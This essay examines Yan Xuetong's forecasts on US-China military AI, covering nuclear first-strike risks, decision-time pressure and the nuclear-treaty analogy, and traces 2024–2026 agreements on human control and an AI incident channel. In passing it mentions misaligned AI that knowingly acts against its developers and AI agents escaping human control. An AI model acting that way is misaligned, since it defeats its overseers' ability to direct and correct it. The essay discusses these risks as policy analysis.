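Several Chinese scholars think that military AI threatens the strategic stability on which Yan relies. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, argue that American military AI could tempt Washington to strike first. AI can help American aircraft and missiles get through Chinese defences. It can also search data from satellites, drones and other sensors for China's missile bases and submarines, and improve American defences against any missiles China had left after a first strike.

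Better tracking is a greater threat to China than to the United States. Cai points out in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence* (2019) that China depends heavily on mobile land-based missiles. These survive by moving and hiding. The United States relies more on submarines and has 14 that carry nuclear missiles. China has six, according to Alex Lewis Richter's survey of Chinese writing on the subject for the Jamestown Foundation.

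Qi, who teaches at Peking University, describes how this could lead either side to start a war, even if neither wants one when the crisis begins. The stronger country may be tempted to destroy the other's nuclear forces because it thinks it can. The weaker one may fear losing its weapons and decide it must "use it or lose it".

Another danger is that commanders will have too little time to decide. Ding and Jiang cite a Carnegie Mellon University project, supported by the American military, that cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. In principle, a faster computer gives a commander more time to think, but if the enemy has also become faster, the commander may have to use the time saved to act first. Saalman (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, the volume that contains Cai's chapter, calls this "strategic time pressure"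 and warns that it pushes leaders to hand more decisions to machines.

A human who formally makes the decision may not be much of a safeguard. Ding and Jiang give the example of Lavender, an Israeli system that picked out suspected targets in Gaza. Its operators said they did little more than approve its choices. Ding and Jiang also note that AI for nuclear decisions would have very little data to learn from. According to *China's AI Arsenal*, China may face a similar problem, because its leaders distrust their inexperienced officers and might use AI to replace the officers' judgement. Some systems the Chinese military has requested analyse public news and social media, which an enemy could flood with false reports.

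Cyberattacks on nuclear command combine these dangers. Richter reports that analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology fear that AI-enabled attacks could paralyse nuclear systems very quickly. Leaders might then feel pressure to use their weapons before they lost control of them, without knowing who had attacked. Other Chinese experts worry that terrorists or a third country could use such attacks to set two nuclear powers against each other. Cai adds that false reports from a hacked missile-tracking system could greatly increase the chance of nuclear war.

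Cai also sees benefits in AI, and calls its effect on nuclear stability "double-edged". Better early warning could prevent a launch by mistake, and better surveillance could reassure each government that the other is not preparing to attack. She also argues that countries now catch up in technology faster. Britain was decades ahead of China at the time of the First Opium War, but she thinks a country can now match some advances within a year or two. That would help keep the great powers in balance, which is close to Yan's view.

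Ding and Jiang also agree with Yan more than they first seem to. They blame the United States for the danger and want China to improve its own military AI, which implies that a more equal balance would be safer. They disagree with him about which dangers come from inequality and which come from the technology. If China's missiles are exposed because American sensors are better, China can reduce the danger by catching up. But false alarms, hacked warning systems and 20-second decisions would remain even if the two countries were equal, and both countries would then have fast, fallible systems instead of only one.

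### An illustration with 200 warheads

Some simple arithmetic shows why equal arsenals don't guarantee stability. The numbers are purely illustrative and do not describe either country's real forces. Suppose that each side has 200 nuclear warheads and that one side strikes first. The number that the victim can land in return is

warheads × share that survives the strike × share that gets past defences.

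The first strike destroys 80% of the victim's warheads without AI-aided tracking and 97% with it. In both cases, missile defences stop half of the surviving warheads.

| | Without AI-aided tracking | With AI-aided tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads before the strike | 200 | 200 |
| Warheads that survive | 40 | 6 |
| Warheads that arrive | 20 | 3 |

The arsenals stay equal, but retaliation falls by 85%. If both sides have the better tracking, whichever strikes first can cut the other's retaliation by that much and gain a large advantage. Parity here makes the situation worse for both, because each has reason to attack and to fear attack.

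The example also shows how better tracking could drive an arms race. The victim would need about 1,330 warheads instead of 200 to land 20 again while losing 97% of its force. Or it could keep its 200 and hide them well enough to bring its losses back down to 80%.

### What Yan could reply

Yan's argument allows a reasonable reply, though he does not make it in his summary. He writes about parity in both the quality and the quantity of equipment, and quality can include the ability to hide. If China matches American sensors with better concealment, more mobile missiles and better early warning, the losses in the example might never reach 97%. Ding and Jiang say China is already working on mobility and concealment for its nuclear forces.

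He could add that no president would knowingly accept the loss of three cities in exchange for victory, and that no attacker could be sure of destroying 97% rather than 80%. Some Chinese experts in Richter's survey doubt that AI can make such a strike possible. They argue that drones with conventional explosives can't destroy hardened silos, and that no navy could deploy enough underwater drones to search the oceans for submarines. AI has improved greatly since they wrote this in 2020, but better software doesn't make a drone's explosives more powerful or reduce the area of the Pacific that drones would have to search.

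This is a strong reply to the worry about a deliberate first strike, but only if "parity" means that both countries can still retaliate after an attack. Almost every theorist of deterrence would agree that this ability is stabilising, but a narrowing gap in equipment doesn't guarantee it. The arms race Yan foresees could even undermine it, since the Chinese military is looking for ways to find American submarines while the United States looks for Chinese missiles.

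The reply does much less to address the risk of accidents, and one remedy for exposed missiles would make accidents more likely. The Jamestown Foundation survey cites a US Defense Department assessment that China is building early-warning sensors that would let it launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads land. China would then have less need to hide its missiles, because it could launch them before they were destroyed. But its leaders would have only minutes to decide whether the warning was real, as Petrov did in 1983.

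## Does he think the two powers can agree limits on military AI?

Yan thinks the United States and China may agree by 2035 on rules for using AI, but he does not forecast limits on AI weapons. The two governments have already agreed on two such rules, one about nuclear weapons in 2024 and one about military AI in 2026, but they have not announced a way to check compliance.

### What he forecasts

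In the 2026 summary, Yan writes that by 2035 the two countries may have developed "some norms" for their competition in cyberspace, mainly to stop cyberattacks from escalating into fighting. He says they may also agree on international norms for "the innovation and application of AI and AGI technologies" in both cyberspace and the physical world. He expects their military dialogue to centre on preventing war, though it "may still be limited to the senior level".

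These are rules of conduct and ways of managing a crisis. The summary includes no forecast of caps on weapon numbers, bans on types of weapon, or inspections. His phrase about the physical world could cover drones and missiles, but he gives no military example, so reading it as a forecast of rules for AI weapons is an inference. Norms like these would be compatible with the arms race he also expects. For example, two governments could promise that a human will approve every major strike and still build as many drones as they can afford.

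The summary appears to contain his first forecast about rules for AI. His earlier remarks on AI were about the economy, so they don't show whether he has become more hopeful or more sceptical about arms control.

### A danger to both countries

Yan thinks the two rivals would cooperate because AGI that acts against human will could be a disaster for both, perhaps as severe as a nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities would then block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world, including in the country that won the war. If AGI could do comparable harm, building it first would not protect a country, and each government would have a selfish reason to want the other to be careful.

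He lists four kinds of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. He credits the list only to "researchers". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which Google DeepMind published in April 2025, lists the same four in the same order. His list very probably comes from that paper, either directly or through Chinese coverage.

In DeepMind's scheme, misuse is when a person uses an AI system to do harm against the developer's wishes, for example to attack a power grid. Misalignment is when the system knowingly does something its developers did not intend. A mistake is harm the system causes without realising it. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, companies and AI systems, where no single one is at fault.

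Only misalignment matches Yan's fear of AGI acting against human will. But in 2026 a chatbot's mistake, rather than misalignment, nearly caused a clash between the two countries, according to a CNN report retold in Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026). That spring, during the conflict with Iran, analysts at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. At the last moment a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless, and the military called off the operation. CNN had four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter.

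This incident involved only a chatbot and people who believed it, not AGI, so it supports setting up a crisis hotline more than it supports making rules about AGI.

Structural risks pose the greatest difficulty for Yan's argument because the arms race is one of them. Each government may deploy a system before it is safe, fearing that the other will do so first. DeepMind's paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment and mostly leaves structural risks aside, so the list offers little support for his argument on the risk that depends most on Washington and Beijing. Donald Trump illustrated the difficulty in September 2026, when he agreed with Xi Jinping on an alert system for AI incidents but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

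### The nuclear precedent

Yan expects the two governments to negotiate with each other first and then promote the result to the rest of the world. He thinks they can lead because their digital technology may be far ahead of everyone else's. He compares this to the way the United States and the Soviet Union spread the norm against nuclear proliferation. In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, the superpowers submitted identical drafts of a non-proliferation treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. The treaty opened for signature the next year, and nearly every country has since joined.

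The precedent shows that bitter rivals can write rules together when they share a fear, in that case of more countries getting nuclear weapons. But it is an odd model for limiting the rivals themselves. The treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons but set no ceiling on the superpowers' arsenals, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until the mid-1980s. A similar treaty on AI might restrict other countries without limiting the American and Chinese militaries.

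Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) of Shanghai Jiao Tong University criticised this kind of reasoning in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the trap of the nuclear analogy"), before Yan's summary appeared. Their targets include a 2023 article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison that drew on nuclear arms control for ways to stop an AI arms race.

Su and Jia argue that nuclear technology is easy to control because it comes from secret laboratories and needs scarce materials, such as uranium and plutonium. AI spreads through open-source code and becomes valuable only when people use it widely, so they think it is more like solar power. They also argue that nuclear regulators know what the danger is, even if they may not know where it is, while nobody can say in advance exactly what danger AI poses. As a result, they think, the great powers have no agreed limit that they both want to keep to.

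They also reject the comparison with the Cold War. They think the world is now multipolar, the American and Chinese economies depend on each other, and AI rules need the cooperation of companies and other countries. They point out that the Cuban missile crisis pushed governments towards nuclear agreements, while AI had produced no comparable crisis when they wrote. They argue that the analogy could even do harm, because countries that remember how the non-proliferation treaty restricted latecomers might rush to develop AI before similar rules take effect.

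The strongest objection to Yan's argument concerns how AI spreads. The Soviet Union never published its bomb designs, but Chinese companies release models that anyone can download, and these are only months behind the best American ones. If the two powers agreed in 2035 to keep advanced AI away from other countries, they could not take back the models those countries already had.

Yan has a better answer on the Cold War, because he disputes that the world is multipolar. AI is one of the fields where he is most clearly right about that. According to Huxiu, in September 2026 American models held the first six places on LMArena, a public ranking of AI models, and Chinese models held seven or eight of the top twenty. The objection that AI has had no crisis was fair in 2025 but is a little weaker after the cargo ship.

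Other writers accept a looser version of the comparison. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* finds "some merit" in it, because superpowers are responsible for managing the risks of powerful technologies. Yang's *'Machine warfare is coming'* reports that Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese military, has said China and the United States should lead in making the rules and not wait for Europe. Both points support the order of negotiation that Yan expects, but they don't show that a treaty would work.

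### Checking software

Inspectors would find AI much harder to check than missiles. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they could count launchers and watch crews destroy them. But a drone that waits for an operator's approval can look identical to one that does not. The difference may be a single software setting, which the owner could change back after the inspectors left. To be more certain, they would need to read the code, which no military would willingly show its main rival because the rival could learn from it how to defeat the weapon.

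Chips and data centres are easier to monitor. Few factories make advanced chips, and a very large data centre is difficult to hide. Su and Jia think that governments should control the components that let AI spread, rather than the finished products. But monitoring chips and data centres would mostly show who can train large models, and would reveal little about whether a particular weapon needs human approval before it acts.

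Norms avoid part of this problem, because a norm can survive without inspections if it requires only what Washington and Beijing would do anyway. No president wants a computer to start a nuclear war, so a promise to leave that decision to humans needs little checking. A promise to keep humans in charge of conventional strikes is much harder to trust, because a military that removes the human may react faster and win, and a rival that fears this may do the same.

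### From Lima to Washington, 2024–2026

The first agreement of this kind came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A column on QOSHE, *Why the US and China must confront the growing risks of AI* (2026), calls this the two countries' first substantive joint statement on the risks of AI, but also "modest, even obvious". The statement does not cover the warning systems that inform the decision, so an AI system could still give a president a false alarm.

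A wider rule would be difficult to agree on. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun says he thinks it is unrealistic to ban AI from nuclear command and communications altogether, partly because AI may have benefits there. He wants the two countries to look for red lines that both can accept.

On 27 November 2025, a year after the Lima statement, China published a white paper on arms control. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Tianjiao Jiang (2026) writes that it was the first such paper to give a chapter to outer space, cyberspace and AI, and takes this as a sign that China will be more active on the subject. Yan's summary appeared six weeks later. By then it was easy to predict that Beijing would want rules, but uncertain whether Washington would agree to any.

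American and Chinese officials met only once under Biden to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. They may be right, but that possibility also gives Beijing a reason to say little.

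The first round took place in New York on 20 September 2026, during trade negotiations between Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives no details about the AI discussion. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

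None of these accounts lists military AI on the agenda. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), Bessent spoke of an emergency hotline and of risks such as AI agents that escape human control. That risk is close to the danger Yan thinks will bring the two countries together. The talks began two days after CNN published its story about the cargo ship, but Huxiu notes that neither government has connected the two. Greer said American chip export controls were not up for discussion.

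Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced the formal agreement. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced both but called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Without a definition, it is unclear whether the channel would have covered that spring's mistaken report about a cargo ship. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each government would have to tell the other.

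### The promise at Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that picks out a single truck would be covered by the first part of this agreement but probably not by the second. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

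This is also Bessent's account. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called at the summit for the two countries to keep AI under human control. His call is compatible with Bessent's account but not specific to weapons. Bessent described an understanding between the leaders, so it is unclear from his account whether officials also held the November round of the dialogue.

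Even so, the agreement closely resembles what Yan forecast. It is a bilateral norm about conduct, it does not limit arsenals, and it came within a year of his summary. He may have been too pessimistic about military contacts. He expected most channels to close under Trump, but new ones are opening. At the September summit, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 2 and 3 November, their militaries held the fourth meeting of a working group on preventing crises, and China's defence ministry said the two sides were coordinating on dialogue "at different levels". The working group still falls far short of regular contact between the officers who command ships and aircraft.

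The second half of Yan's route, in which other countries adopt what the two powers agree, looks much less likely for now. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI. Stan reports that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already written that dialogue with China "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump's term ends six years before 2035, so a later president could take a different view.

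Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, also thinks a global convention on military AI is unrealistic in the current climate. In a lecture at Tsinghua in the summer of 2026, which Yang reported, he said countries broadly agree on some principles, including human control over the use of force and keeping AI out of nuclear command. He suggested a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define, and said he wished the United States and China would discuss it.

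A moratorium would restrict what the two countries build, which goes further than anything Yan forecasts or the two leaders have announced. The scientists could build on unofficial talks about loss of control and AI-enabled cyberattacks, which Chinese and American experts have held for several years, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a publication from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua. The experts have also worked on agreeing what their terms mean, while the two governments have yet to agree on a definition of "incident".
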